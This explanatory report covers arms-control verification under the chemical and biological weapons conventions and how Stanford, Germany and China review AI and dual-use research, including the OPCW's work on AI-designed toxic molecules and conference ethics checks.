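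The guidelines are voluntary. They are probably most useful in teaching, because a doctoral student who has never heard of Schedule 1 won't know to ask for a licence.

### Chemicals that no schedule lists

Chemists can also make very toxic substances that the schedules don't list. On February 14, 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine. Russia denies killing him. Epibatidine, which the OPCW's Director-General described as more toxic than VX, comes from a South American frog. Researchers have made it since the 1990s in the hope of finding new painkillers, but they gave up on using it as a drug because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one.

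The Convention's ban is much wider than its verification system. Epibatidine, for example, is not in any schedule, so a laboratory can make it without a declaration under the treaty. The Director-General confirmed that using it to kill someone would still count as using a chemical weapon, whether it was extracted from a frog or made in a laboratory.

Members can add chemicals to the schedules, but the process is slow. After a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, four new entries in Schedule 1 took more than two years to take effect. The schedules also can't include molecules that nobody has thought of, and computers now make it much easier to come up with new ones.

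*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues, describes a test in which they changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model so that it would look for toxic molecules. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, the model proposed tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known chemical weapons.

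The researchers made none of these molecules, and many might have turned out to be less toxic than predicted, or impossible to make or store. The test was strong evidence that software could suggest dangerous molecules but weak evidence that an amateur could produce one. Someone with a list of candidates would still need ingredients, equipment and practical skill, which have long been the main barriers to making chemical weapons.

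Computational molecule design also exposes a gap in verification. Designing molecules for use as weapons would violate the treaty's ban on developing chemical weapons, but inspectors check declared sites and quantities, and a computer search uses no chemicals for them to measure. The 2026 US policy on pathogen research leaves a similar gap by exempting most purely computational work.

### The OPCW's work on AI

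The working group had 15 members from 14 countries and spent 2025 on its report, which makes 16 recommendations. Besides toxic molecules, the group examined software that plans how to make a chemical and laboratories that carry out experiments by remote control. The report cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running these "cloud laboratories". A customer could order an experiment without buying the ingredients or touching the equipment, so monitoring purchases may give authorities "only a partial picture".

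The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the group mostly recommends gathering information and persuading others. It wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell chemical design tools and to encourage them to check their users. It also proposes partnerships with AI developers and scientific journals, and a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual query patterns or attempts to hide a user's identity.

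Warning signs will work best where a company runs the tool and keeps records, and won't help much with open-source software on a researcher's own computer. A toxicologist's ordinary questions may look suspicious to someone outside the field, so authorities would need to ask about the project before drawing conclusions. Universities could help by telling companies which of their researchers have a good reason to study toxic chemicals.

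The group also wants the OPCW to use AI in its own work, for instance to turn old declarations into searchable data and look for inconsistencies, with experts checking the results. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Germany's deputy representative welcomed the report and the creation of an AI adviser post. In June 2026 the OPCW devoted its annual Seoul workshop on peaceful chemistry to AI for the first time, according to *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (Indian Chemical News, 2026).

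The OPCW has been paying outside researchers to test some of these ideas. In July 2024 it launched an AI Research Challenge, offering four awards of up to €65,000 for one-year projects (OPCW 2024). The EU and Britain funded it. *Enhance OPCW's ability to detect and respond* (2025), a reposted announcement, names the winners as the Korea Military Academy, the Dutch research organisation TNO, Britain's Dstl and one civilian university, the University of Alberta in Canada.

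Alberta's project, *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025), aims to build a reference library that would help the OPCW recognise known and unknown chemical weapons. The Korean academy is collecting data on the toxicity of organophosphorus compounds, the family that includes nerve agents, and on how easily they evaporate. The evaporation data help inspectors judge whether they risk breathing in a chemical. *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures* (2025) says the results should also help inspectors plan missions.

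All four teams were due to submit final reports by the end of 2025. In March 2026 the working group still expected the challenge to provide useful information but reported no findings, and no results appear to have been published since. It is too early to say whether the projects have improved detection. The group insisted that the OPCW and its designated laboratories test any such model against reference standards before relying on it.

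Alberta's models resemble the one in the 2022 paper, since both predict which new molecules would be poisonous. Detecting an unfamiliar weapon may require knowing what it would look like, so the OPCW has good reason to want the library. The working group goes further and recommends looking for ways to make chemical weapons from ingredients that the schedules don't control. The results would reveal gaps in the treaty's lists, but they would also help anyone trying to exploit those gaps.

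Keeping the results secret would be hard. In March 2026 the OPCW told its members that, since the Executive Council's previous session in October, it had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and an advanced malware campaign. A university that does this research may face similar attacks and have weaker defences, and its researchers will want to publish. The OPCW and its academic partners would have to agree before a project starts which results the researchers can publish in a journal.

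## The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors

A university that makes 300 grams of a nitrogen mustard can expect a visit from the OPCW, but no international inspectors will visit one that grows anthrax bacteria, because the Biological Weapons Convention never created any. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and now has 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

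### A ban based on purpose

Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that they can't justify for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. They also may not have weapons or equipment designed to deliver such agents. An older agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of biological weapons in war.

The convention has no schedules or weight limits, so a university may hold any pathogen if it has a peaceful reason. This wording already covers a virus that somebody might design on a computer next year, whereas it took more than two years to add Novichok agents to the chemical schedules. But it would give inspectors nothing simple to measure. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, defends the definition but says the treaty's critical weakness is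 the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of verification.

The negotiators left out inspections partly because many governments thought biological weapons had little military value. Britain had proposed in 1968 to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, and the United States gave up its own biological programme in 1969. The Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections. It then broke the treaty with a large secret programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

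A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. In 2022, Russia became the first to use the Security Council procedure, over laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had supported. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while three Council members voted against and ten abstained.

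### The protocol that failed

Iraq's biological weapons programme drew attention to the convention's lack of inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. The convention's members set up a group of government experts, VEREX, to look for ways of checking compliance. It evaluated 21 measures, which are listed in Pearson's *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (1997). Inspectors could apply 12 from outside a site, such as reading scientific publications, and nine from inside, such as interviewing staff and taking samples. VEREX concluded in 1993 that combinations of these measures would strengthen the convention, though some of the technology had shortcomings.

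Negotiators began work on a legally binding protocol in 1995. Pearson (1999), in *Visits*, describes three kinds of visit in the drafts:

- visits to declared facilities chosen at random, to encourage governments to declare accurately;
- visits to clear up a question about a declaration, if letters and a meeting had not settled it;
- visits at a government's request, to give advice.

One working text suggested about 140 visits a year in total, compared with the 200 industry inspections the OPCW carried out in 2025. In 1999 a group of non-aligned and other countries put forward an option to limit random visits to biodefence facilities and level 4 laboratories, which few universities have. Pearson, who was at the University of Bradford, objected that governments would then take less care over their other declarations and that many countries would never receive a random visit.

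*Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes how the talks ended. Two of the three writers had taken part in them. After years of work, the draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text in 2001, and the United States rejected it that July.

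The US government said the protocol would be ineffective and worried about revealing information on its biodefence work. American drug and biotechnology companies feared that visits would lead to the theft of commercial secrets. These objections are compatible, because a visitor might learn a company's production method without learning whether a government had a hidden weapons plant elsewhere.

The United States was one of several obstacles. Other major powers shared some of its concerns, and China, Iran, Pakistan and several other countries wanted to return to the disputed draft. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the US government had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive, but American inspectors who found such a device in another country would probably have suspected a violation.

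### What visits could establish

Governments ran few practice visits before they had to decide on the BWC protocol. Mathews counted about 70 national trial inspections of the chemical industry before the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only a few for biology, in *Approaching an "End-Game" in the Negotiation of the BWC Protocol*. Countries reported the biological visits separately, and nobody analysed the results together. Britain and Brazil held a joint visit in 1996, and Canada submitted a paper describing a practice visit to a defence research establishment.

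These exercises mainly tested how much trouble a visit would cause. Employees of biotechnology and drug companies told Mathews that an occasional visit would be no problem, since regulators already inspected them often. According to Pearson, the British and Brazilian exercise also showed that visitors could usefully stay longer to give technical advice. But a host that volunteers for a practice visit is unlikely to be hiding a weapons programme, so the exercises were a poor test of whether inspectors would catch one. Mathews was also writing about companies, which are more used to such inspections than university laboratories are.

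In January 1991 British and American specialists visited four Soviet research institutes suspected of weapons work. At Obolensk, near Moscow, they saw a test chamber with dented walls. Their hosts gave an innocent explanation for the dents. The visitors left convinced that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they couldn't prove it.

UN inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers, but when they visited Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said made animal feed, they found no proof that it was anything else. The best evidence came from suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. Trade records would be much less help at a university, because a research group that misused its laboratory might need only a few litres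 of nutrients from its usual supplier.

### Yearly declarations

The convention's main substitute for verification is a set of confidence-building measures, which members agreed in 1986 and later expanded. Every year, governments are supposed to send the convention's support unit in Geneva forms about their laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, laws and vaccine plants. Universities mainly appear in the form for high-containment laboratories, which covers each one's funding, size and type of work. Germany's public declarations, for example, include the level 4 laboratory at the University of Marburg.

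In 2023, 54% of members sent in forms, according to Espona's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. According to the support unit's 2025 report, cited in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, 113 members, or about 60%, did so that year. Of these, 74 restricted access to their forms, so the public could read declarations from 39 countries, about a fifth of the membership.

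Espona notes that some forms are incomplete or inconsistent, and that the support unit has no mandate to assess them. If a government leaves out a university laboratory, the unit can't investigate. Missing forms are weak evidence of a secret programme, because some governments struggle to collect the information. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed training for these governments and suggested that they submit partial forms until they could complete the full set.

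### Visits by invitation

In 2011 France proposed that members invite one another to review how they carry out the convention. Espona describes six such exercises:

| Host | Year | What participants visited |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2013 | Two laboratories |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands | 2015 | Five facilities |
| Germany | 2016 | A military microbiology institute in Munich |
| Morocco | 2017 | Five institutions |
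| Georgia | 2018 | One facility, including a level 3 laboratory |
| Kyrgyzstan | 2022 | None; officials and experts gave presentations |

The host of a visit chooses the subject, the guests and what they see, and critics say this limits how much confidence the visit can create. Georgia let visitors into a laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia had accused of weapons work, and Russia continued to make such accusations afterwards. The visits are more useful for exchanging advice on safety and law. Espona adds that they bring officials together with scientific institutions, which may be the main benefit for a university.

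### The Tianjin guidelines

Universities have had more influence over codes of conduct. In the mid-2010s China proposed a model code for biologists to the convention's members, and Pakistan later joined the proposal. Tianjin University in China then developed the idea with the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 science academies. Scientists from about 20 countries contributed to the resulting Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, published in July 2021.

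The guidelines contain ten principles, on matters such as obeying the law, training, managing research projects and publishing results responsibly. Under one of them, institutions should recognise that others could misuse their research, keep their expertise, equipment and buildings from being used for harm, and set up ways of finding and reducing these risks. A university can decide how to do this. Unlike the 2026 US policy on pathogen research, the guidelines don't require a committee of a certain size or set deadlines or penalties.

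The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines, but the convention's members have not agreed on how to refer to them. In the October 2025 draft, members would "welcome" the guidelines as a useful voluntary model. In August 2026, when the verb was "acknowledge", members argued over the sentence, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie. The United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Iran preferred "take note". China said that an earlier text had used "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

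There is much less evidence that universities use the guidelines than that organisations support them. The guidelines include no request to report adoption, so there is no official register, and an academy's endorsement doesn't oblige its country's universities to change anything. A university with a working biosafety committee might already meet most of the principles. The guidelines probably matter most in countries with few rules of their own, where a university can adapt them without waiting for a law.

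### The working group's last session

In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, which put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group can adopt its report only by consensus. Delegates had agreed on about half the draft by the end of the December 2025 session, according to CBW Events. By the end of the August 2026 session, they had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally.

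This figure may overstate how close the group is to success, because governments can abandon every agreed paragraph if the whole report fails. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, compared the task to climbing the Himalaya, where the last steps are the problem. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. Countries also disagree about export controls, because some importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials.

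The working group's final session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, and the next review conference is due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would not create inspectors. The draft proposes another working group to develop verification measures, and the October 2025 version would have had that new group report to the review conference due in 2032.

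### The proposal to verify with AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave few details. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that such a system could translate and compare the yearly declarations, then check them against scientific papers, patents, public budgets, purchases and notices about new facilities. It might flag a sudden change in a laboratory's purchases, or a drop in publications from a group that normally publishes often. The IAEA already searches scientific literature in a similar way.

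If a university group that has published on plague bacteria for ten years suddenly stops, the system could detect this within months, whatever language the group published in. But the professor may have retired or lost a grant, a company may have paid for the work and kept it confidential, or the group may have moved to a secret military project. The publication record would look much the same in each case, so somebody would have to ask the government, which could give a false answer.

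The system would also have the least data on countries that restrict access to their forms or send none, because it could read only public declarations. Like the IAEA's searches, it would raise the most questions about universities in open countries, and those universities might publish less as a result. A government could also plant false information to mislead the system. *Georgetown Security Studies Review* therefore recommends a voluntary one-year trial in which people would review every flag and governments could reply.

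Members would also have to decide who runs the system, since many would distrust one under American control. Even with better software, a legal duty to supply information would still be necessary, and the United States has been reluctant to accept one. Without that duty, the system could use only what governments, companies and scientists chose to disclose or what others could observe.

### Can anyone verify biological research?

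Sceptics argue that inspectors can't count microbes as they count plutonium or nerve agent, because microbes reproduce. Bacteria that double every half hour multiply about a millionfold in ten hours, given enough food. A laboratory could pass an inventory check in the morning, start growing a large batch that evening, and destroy it before the next visit, keeping one small vial to begin again.

Equipment is also a poor guide to a site's purpose. Revill and colleagues note that factories with disposable fermentation equipment can switch quickly between products. A vaccine developer and a weapons developer may need the same strain and animal tests. Sceptics also fear that a clean inspection report would falsely clear a cheating government, which would be worse than no report.

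Supporters reply that inspectors don't need to count microbes. A weapons programme that could supply an army also needs staff, buildings, large orders of materials and ways to spread the agent, and some combinations of these are hard to explain away. Tools have improved since VEREX. Commercial satellite images now show details as small as 30 centimetres, compared with 5 to 10 metres in the early 1990s, and laboratories can identify the genetic material of every organism in a sample. Pearson also argued that a government would be unlikely to do forbidden work at a site that might receive a random visit. It could use a secret site, but it would lose the cover of a normal laboratory and have more to hide.

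The two sides are partly thinking of different programmes. Iraq's purchases support the case for checking large state programmes, though inspectors there had powers that no government would accept voluntarily. The sceptics have a stronger case on small programmes. Revill and colleagues, who favour a new look at verification technology, accept that it can give little assurance about small-scale work in a distrusted country. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, adds that a gap remains between what is technically possible and what member states think.

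University research is nearly always small-scale. Visitors could confirm that a laboratory exists and that its staff, animals and records fit the work its government has declared. If the scientists were studying a dangerous strain to develop a vaccine, they could check whether the university had approved the project and who funded it. It would be much harder for them to find out whether an army elsewhere was using the results.

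## How universities review AI research: Stanford, Germany and China

A visitor to a biology laboratory can compare its freezers and animals with what the government has declared, but an AI project may leave nothing to see except code and a bill for computing time. No treaty requires states to declare AI projects, so any check has to come from the university, a funder or national law.

### What human-subjects committees leave out

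American universities have an institutional review board (IRB) that approves research on people and is separate from the biosafety committee. It considers risks to participants, such as a drug's side effects or a leak of confidential survey answers. Under the federal rule 45 CFR 46.111, the board weighs these risks against the expected benefits but should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

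Without the limit, a board could block a study of prison sentences because its members disliked the policies the results might support. But most worries about AI concern the long-range effects that the limit excludes. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) add in *ESR* that many AI projects never reach a board at all, because boards like Stanford's do not count research about an algorithm as research about people.

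*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the health department's advisory committee on human research (SACHRP), recommends that review boards also try to reduce risks to living people whom a study endangers but does not enroll. This would help a vaccine trial participant's relatives, who might catch the vaccine virus, but not people whom a government later tracks with a university's software, because that harm comes from applying the results.

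### How much AI research universities still do

Universities now build few notable AI models. Industry accounts for more than 90% of them, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The previous edition gave the share as nearly 90% for 2024, up from 60% in 2023. The computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which few university budgets can match.

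These figures understate what universities contribute because they count models rather than ideas. The previous edition still ranked universities as the leading source of highly cited AI research. Small models can also be dangerous. In a 2022 test, a small, specialised drug-discovery model of a kind that many chemistry departments could run proposed thousands of toxic molecules. University committees can do little about the largest general-purpose models, but they could do a good deal about specialised models in biology and chemistry.

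### Stanford: a condition for receiving a grant

In 2020 Stanford began requiring an extra review, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), for grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its designers tied the review to grants because researchers often seek funding, whereas most AI work at Stanford needs no one's permission.

Each applicant attaches a statement of about a page or more describing the risks that the project poses to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. In it, they also set out principles that others in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how the project's design applies them. The review's designers added the section on principles because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

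HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the ones it would like to fund to the panel. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, but applicants never see the ratings. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, clears some and asks the other applicants to respond to its comments. The first comments are anonymous and the panel's chairs handle the later exchanges, which makes it easier to criticise a colleague. The panel then recommends whether to release the money, but HAI makes the final decision.

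Other funders also ask about a project's effects on society, but seldom about harms, which Stanford's applicants have to mention. The US National Science Foundation, for example, judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts". *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that applicants have little incentive to mention negative effects, because funders' criteria focus on public benefit.

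### What the study of 41 proposals measured

Bernstein and colleagues studied the first year, in which the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller seed grants. It asked the researchers on all six large grants and ten of the seed grants to respond to its comments, and in the end it supported all 41.

Of the 35 researchers who led the seed projects, 23 answered a survey. Of these, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Interviews with people from 15 projects suggested a smaller effect. Only four interviewees could name something specific they had changed, although six more, whose projects had barely started, expected the review to influence them. One engineering group was considering making privacy its main research question.

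Ten of the 35 seed-grant statements mentioned dual use, and reviewers raised it as a new concern on eight proposals. One team of earth scientists and computer scientists wanted to build models that interpret satellite images for environmental purposes. They acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use the models for surveillance, but thought such governments already had better data, and promised to work only on environmental applications. The reviewers objected that naming a possible misuse does not prevent it. They suggested studying how people in each area are already being watched, then let the project go ahead without asking for a reply.

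Bernstein and colleagues wanted the panel to coach researchers, but found that its members tended to act as reviewers instead. Members also disagreed about how readily to recommend rejection. Coaching may be the right approach for a professor who has never thought about surveillance, but it would do little to stop a project that should not happen. The panel supported every proposal during the year, so the results don't show whether it would ever stop one.

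The study has other limits, most of which Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge. They did not measure what researchers thought before the review, and a few applicants had chosen the grant because of the review. A third of those surveyed did not reply. The people who designed the review also evaluated it, though outsiders conducted the interviews. Most importantly, the study measured researchers' opinions and what reviewers wrote, but couldn't measure whether any technology did less harm, which might take ten years to find out.

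Some of the benefits were to the researchers' reputations. Of those surveyed, 73% agreed that the review made public criticism of their project less likely. Concern about reputation also prompted useful thinking about misuse. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues on the one-page form, thinking up bad uses of their technology so that the panel wouldn't embarrass them.

HAI kept requiring the statement in later rounds of seed grants. But most of the detailed evidence on how the review works comes from that first year, before chatbots became widely used and before reviewers had much reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

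### Germany: many committees that only advise

Germany's system covers all subjects but arose largely because of virology. In the interview *Militärforschung* (2026), Britta Siegmund, a vice president of the German Research Foundation (DFG), traces public debate on dual-use research to the bird flu papers of 2012. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, called for a law and a national commission to review the most dangerous biological research. The DFG and the national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, chose self-regulation instead. They argued that research methods change constantly and that nobody can reliably predict how others will use the results.

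They set up a Joint Committee, usually of 12 researchers, which Siegmund now co-chairs. It advises universities, publishes model rules and collects information from local committees for ethics in security-relevant research (KEFs, from the German initials), but it doesn't normally judge projects. Research is "security-relevant" if others could misuse its results to harm people, their freedom, the environment or peaceful coexistence. It is "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and the damage could be serious. Leopoldina reports that the Joint Committee's mandate now runs until 2030.

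Germany had at least 122 local committees advising more than 300 institutions by September 2024, according to *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024). Fifteen Bavarian universities share one committee, and about a third of institutions rely on a single commissioner instead. The Joint Committee's four surveys found at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about 15 a year nationwide. The committees advised outright against nine.

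The latest survey covered 2022 and 2023 and recorded 30 projects, which went to just 11 committees. The true number of cases is higher, because only 72 of the 142 contact people answered. Seven of the recorded projects were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science. The contact people gave no subject for the other 15. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert mention no AI project in their account of these cases. The closest case is simulation software that could be useful for fluid mechanics and semiconductors. The committee partly discouraged the project because an American and a Chinese company with close military ties were involved.

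The two outright refusals were also based on who the partners were. One committee judged an energy project to be plainly an arms collaboration, and the other objected to Chinese partners known to work with their country's military. The committees were set up to consider misuse, but it is easier to agree about a partner's military ties than about what a result might lead to. So some of them come close to doing the job of a civil clause.

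When the research itself was the problem, committees usually set conditions. One committee asked researchers working with potentially pandemic pathogens to bring risky results back to it before publishing them. In another case, the committee advised using a higher biosafety level than the state authority had required. Eleven of the 30 projects went ahead with conditions and seven without any.

These conditions are advice, and the researcher remains responsible for deciding what to do. Funders give the advice some weight. The DFG asks applicants who see a direct risk of serious misuse to weigh the benefits against that risk in their application, and to attach the committee's opinion if their university requires one. The federal research ministry has put a similar condition in calls for international projects on quantum technology and the bioeconomy. A researcher without such a grant can ignore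 the committee's advice or not consult it at all.

Many researchers may not know that their committee exists. On a scale from 0 to 100, the contact people rated their committee's visibility below 50 on average. Computer scientists have particular reason to overlook it, since they rarely handle anything that looks dangerous. The informatics department at the University of Hamburg deals with this by asking about misuse and military use in its own ethics form, next to the questions on data protection, so that the form also reaches people who would never have asked for advice.

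In October 2026 Germany's governing parties called for firmer rules after a dispute over Chinese partnerships at CISPA, a national centre for computer security research. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Koalition will neue Regeln für Forschungs-Kooperationen mit China* (2026) reports that the Christian Democrats want to make federal funding conditional on protecting sensitive knowledge. Research organisations would have until the end of the year to write binding rules for work with countries outside the EU, or the government would write them. The Social Democrats want a list of sensitive technologies. A year earlier, Hummert had suggested to parliament in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2025) that every institution have a research security committee modelled on the KEFs.

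Heads of research organisations also want clearer guidance, according to *Forscher wollen Maßnahmen gegen Wissenschaftsspionage*, but Fraunhofer's president, Holger Hanselka, rejects blanket bans. All this concerns knowledge leaking abroad. A committee busy checking foreign partners may have less time to ask whether a project would be dangerous in anybody's hands. The Joint Committee's 2024 report warns against giving the KEFs too many new tasks, but DFG and Leopoldina's model rules, revised in December 2025, now also advise committees on taking on wider responsibilities.

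### China: approval before work begins

China's rules followed a failure of university oversight. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies. Government investigators said he had forged the ethics approval. He had been on unpaid leave, and the university said it had not known about the work. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and the government began building a national system of science ethics review.

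Ten Chinese government bodies, led by the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued trial measures on ethics review that took effect on December 1, 2023. They apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. Those working in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The older committees covered research on people and animals. The new rules also cover research that involves neither but might create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development, which closes much of the gap that American review boards leave.

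A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in the science, in ethics and in law, and people from outside the organisation. At least five members must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and the work can't start without its approval. The committee checks approved projects at least once a year. A university without a suitable committee can ask another organisation's committee to do the review.

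Seven kinds of research need a further review by outside experts, whom the responsible ministry or local government chooses. Three of them involve AI:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that pose risks to safety or health.

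The other four include creating new species with major effects on people or the environment, and some work on human embryos and brain implants. The expert group has at least five members, none of them from the university's committee. The university committee has to check the progress of these projects every six months.

The entry on public opinion reflects the government's concern with political control as well as ethics. A sociologist who builds a system to recommend news articles could need approval from experts chosen by the government. The rule protects readers from manipulation, but it could also discourage research the authorities find inconvenient.

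In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures that applied only to AI. The draft kept the three AI entries on the list and named what reviewers should examine, including fairness, human control, transparency and whether someone can be held responsible. It also proposed local service centres that could review projects for organisations without their own committee. These would help small companies most, but a university whose committee has no AI specialists could use one too.

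Little is publicly known about how the committees treat AI projects. Universities must register their committees on a national platform and report on their work every year, but these reports go to the government. There is no Chinese equivalent of the German surveys, so outsiders can't tell how many AI projects the committees have refused or sent to experts. The rules look stronger on paper than Stanford's or Germany's, but a committee can apply them leniently, especially if its university wants to lead in AI. He Jiankui's case also shows that a researcher can evade a requirement for approval.

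### One project under three systems

Suppose a university group wants to train a model that predicts which mutations would help a flu virus escape the antibodies people already have. Vaccine makers could use it to prepare for new strains, but someone else could use it to choose mutations for a more dangerous virus. Researchers at Harvard and Oxford published such a model, EVEscape, in 2023. The group in this example uses public gene sequences, does no laboratory work and plans to put the finished model online.

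| | Stanford | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | An application for a grant that requires the review | The researcher's own judgement, or a funder's question | Possible ethical risks to health |
| Who decides | The funder, after the panel's recommendation | The researcher, after the committee's advice | The university's committee |
| Can the check stop the work? | It can hold back that grant | Not by itself | Yes |
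| What outsiders can see | Occasional studies | Survey totals | Very little |
| What the university gains | Release of the money, and some protection from criticism | Advice, and support for a grant application | Permission to start |
| What it costs | A short statement and perhaps some correspondence | Between a week and three months | Usually up to 30 days |

Stanford's human-subjects board and biosafety committee would have nothing to review, because the work would involve no human participants or genetic material. The 2026 federal policy on pathogen research exempts most purely computational work. If the group applied to HAI for funding, reviewers could ask whether it needed to release the whole model, and HAI could withhold the money until it got a good answer. Nobody at the university would have to ask that question if a company or another foundation funded the work.

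A German researcher would first ask herself whether others could misuse the results "directly". She could honestly answer no, because someone would still have to make the virus, which takes skill and equipment. If she consulted the committee anyway, its guiding questions would lead it to consider the project more broadly, including whether published work already poses the same risks, how large the damage could be, and what harm might follow from not doing the research. The committee could advise her to return with the finished model before releasing it, which would be useful because nobody can know at the start how accurate its predictions will be.

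In China the project would need approval because of its possible effects on health. It probably wouldn't need review by the outside experts, because the entry on new species covers making an organism, not predicting its mutations, and the model makes no decisions on its own. The news recommendation system would be reviewed more closely than the virus model.

Reviewers in all three systems would also find it hard to choose a safeguard. The group could leave dangerous viruses out of the model's training data. The Arc Institute, working with Stanford and other partners, did this in 2025 with Evo 2, a large genetic model, leaving out viruses that infect animals and plants. James Black and colleagues then trained the published model further on 110 viruses that infect people, and recovered some of the missing ability. Their version was only modestly better than chance at spotting coronavirus mutations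 that escape immunity, so the safeguard still had some value. But a committee that required this safeguard and then allowed open release could not be sure that it would last.

Controls on the step from computer to laboratory might do more good. Germany's parliamentary technology assessment office has suggested that funders could require researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. In October 2026 the research ministry told parliament that it was considering the recommendations and had no specific rule on grant holders' suppliers, according to F-NEWS's *Gefahr durch KI-Viren*. The office also found it unlikely that AI currently lowers the barriers decisively for people without expertise. The flu model would mainly help people who already know how to make a virus, and most of them work in the kind of laboratory that would want the model for vaccines.

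### Checks by AI conferences

If no university committee sees the flu project, a conference reviewer may be the first outsider to ask about its risks. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began asking authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. In 2021 it replaced this with a checklist and ethics guidelines, and let reviewers flag papers for specialists to examine.

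Ethics reviews at AI conferences affect few papers. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions in 2021. It rejected one on ethical grounds and accepted several on condition that the authors made changes, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). Another major conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023, about 4% of those submitted. An ethics flag can concern consent, privacy or discrimination as well as misuse, so the number of dual-use cases was smaller.

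The check also comes late, as it did with the bird flu papers. Many AI researchers post their papers online before or during review, sometimes with the code and the model. A conference that rejects a paper can deny the researchers a publication or a prize, but it can't withdraw files that people have already downloaded. Timing is Bernstein and colleagues' main argument for reviewing projects at the grant stage, before researchers have settled on their data and methods.

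Conference review has two advantages over Stanford's. It reaches authors in every country, including company researchers who never apply for a university grant, and reviewers can examine a finished result instead of a plan. It works best alongside an early check. For example, if a group has promised a funder to limit access to its model, reviewers could ask whether it has done so.

### Academic exemptions in AI law

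Legislators have mostly left university AI research to these voluntary or internal checks. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts AI built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a university hospital that tries out a diagnostic system on its patients can't rely on this second exemption.

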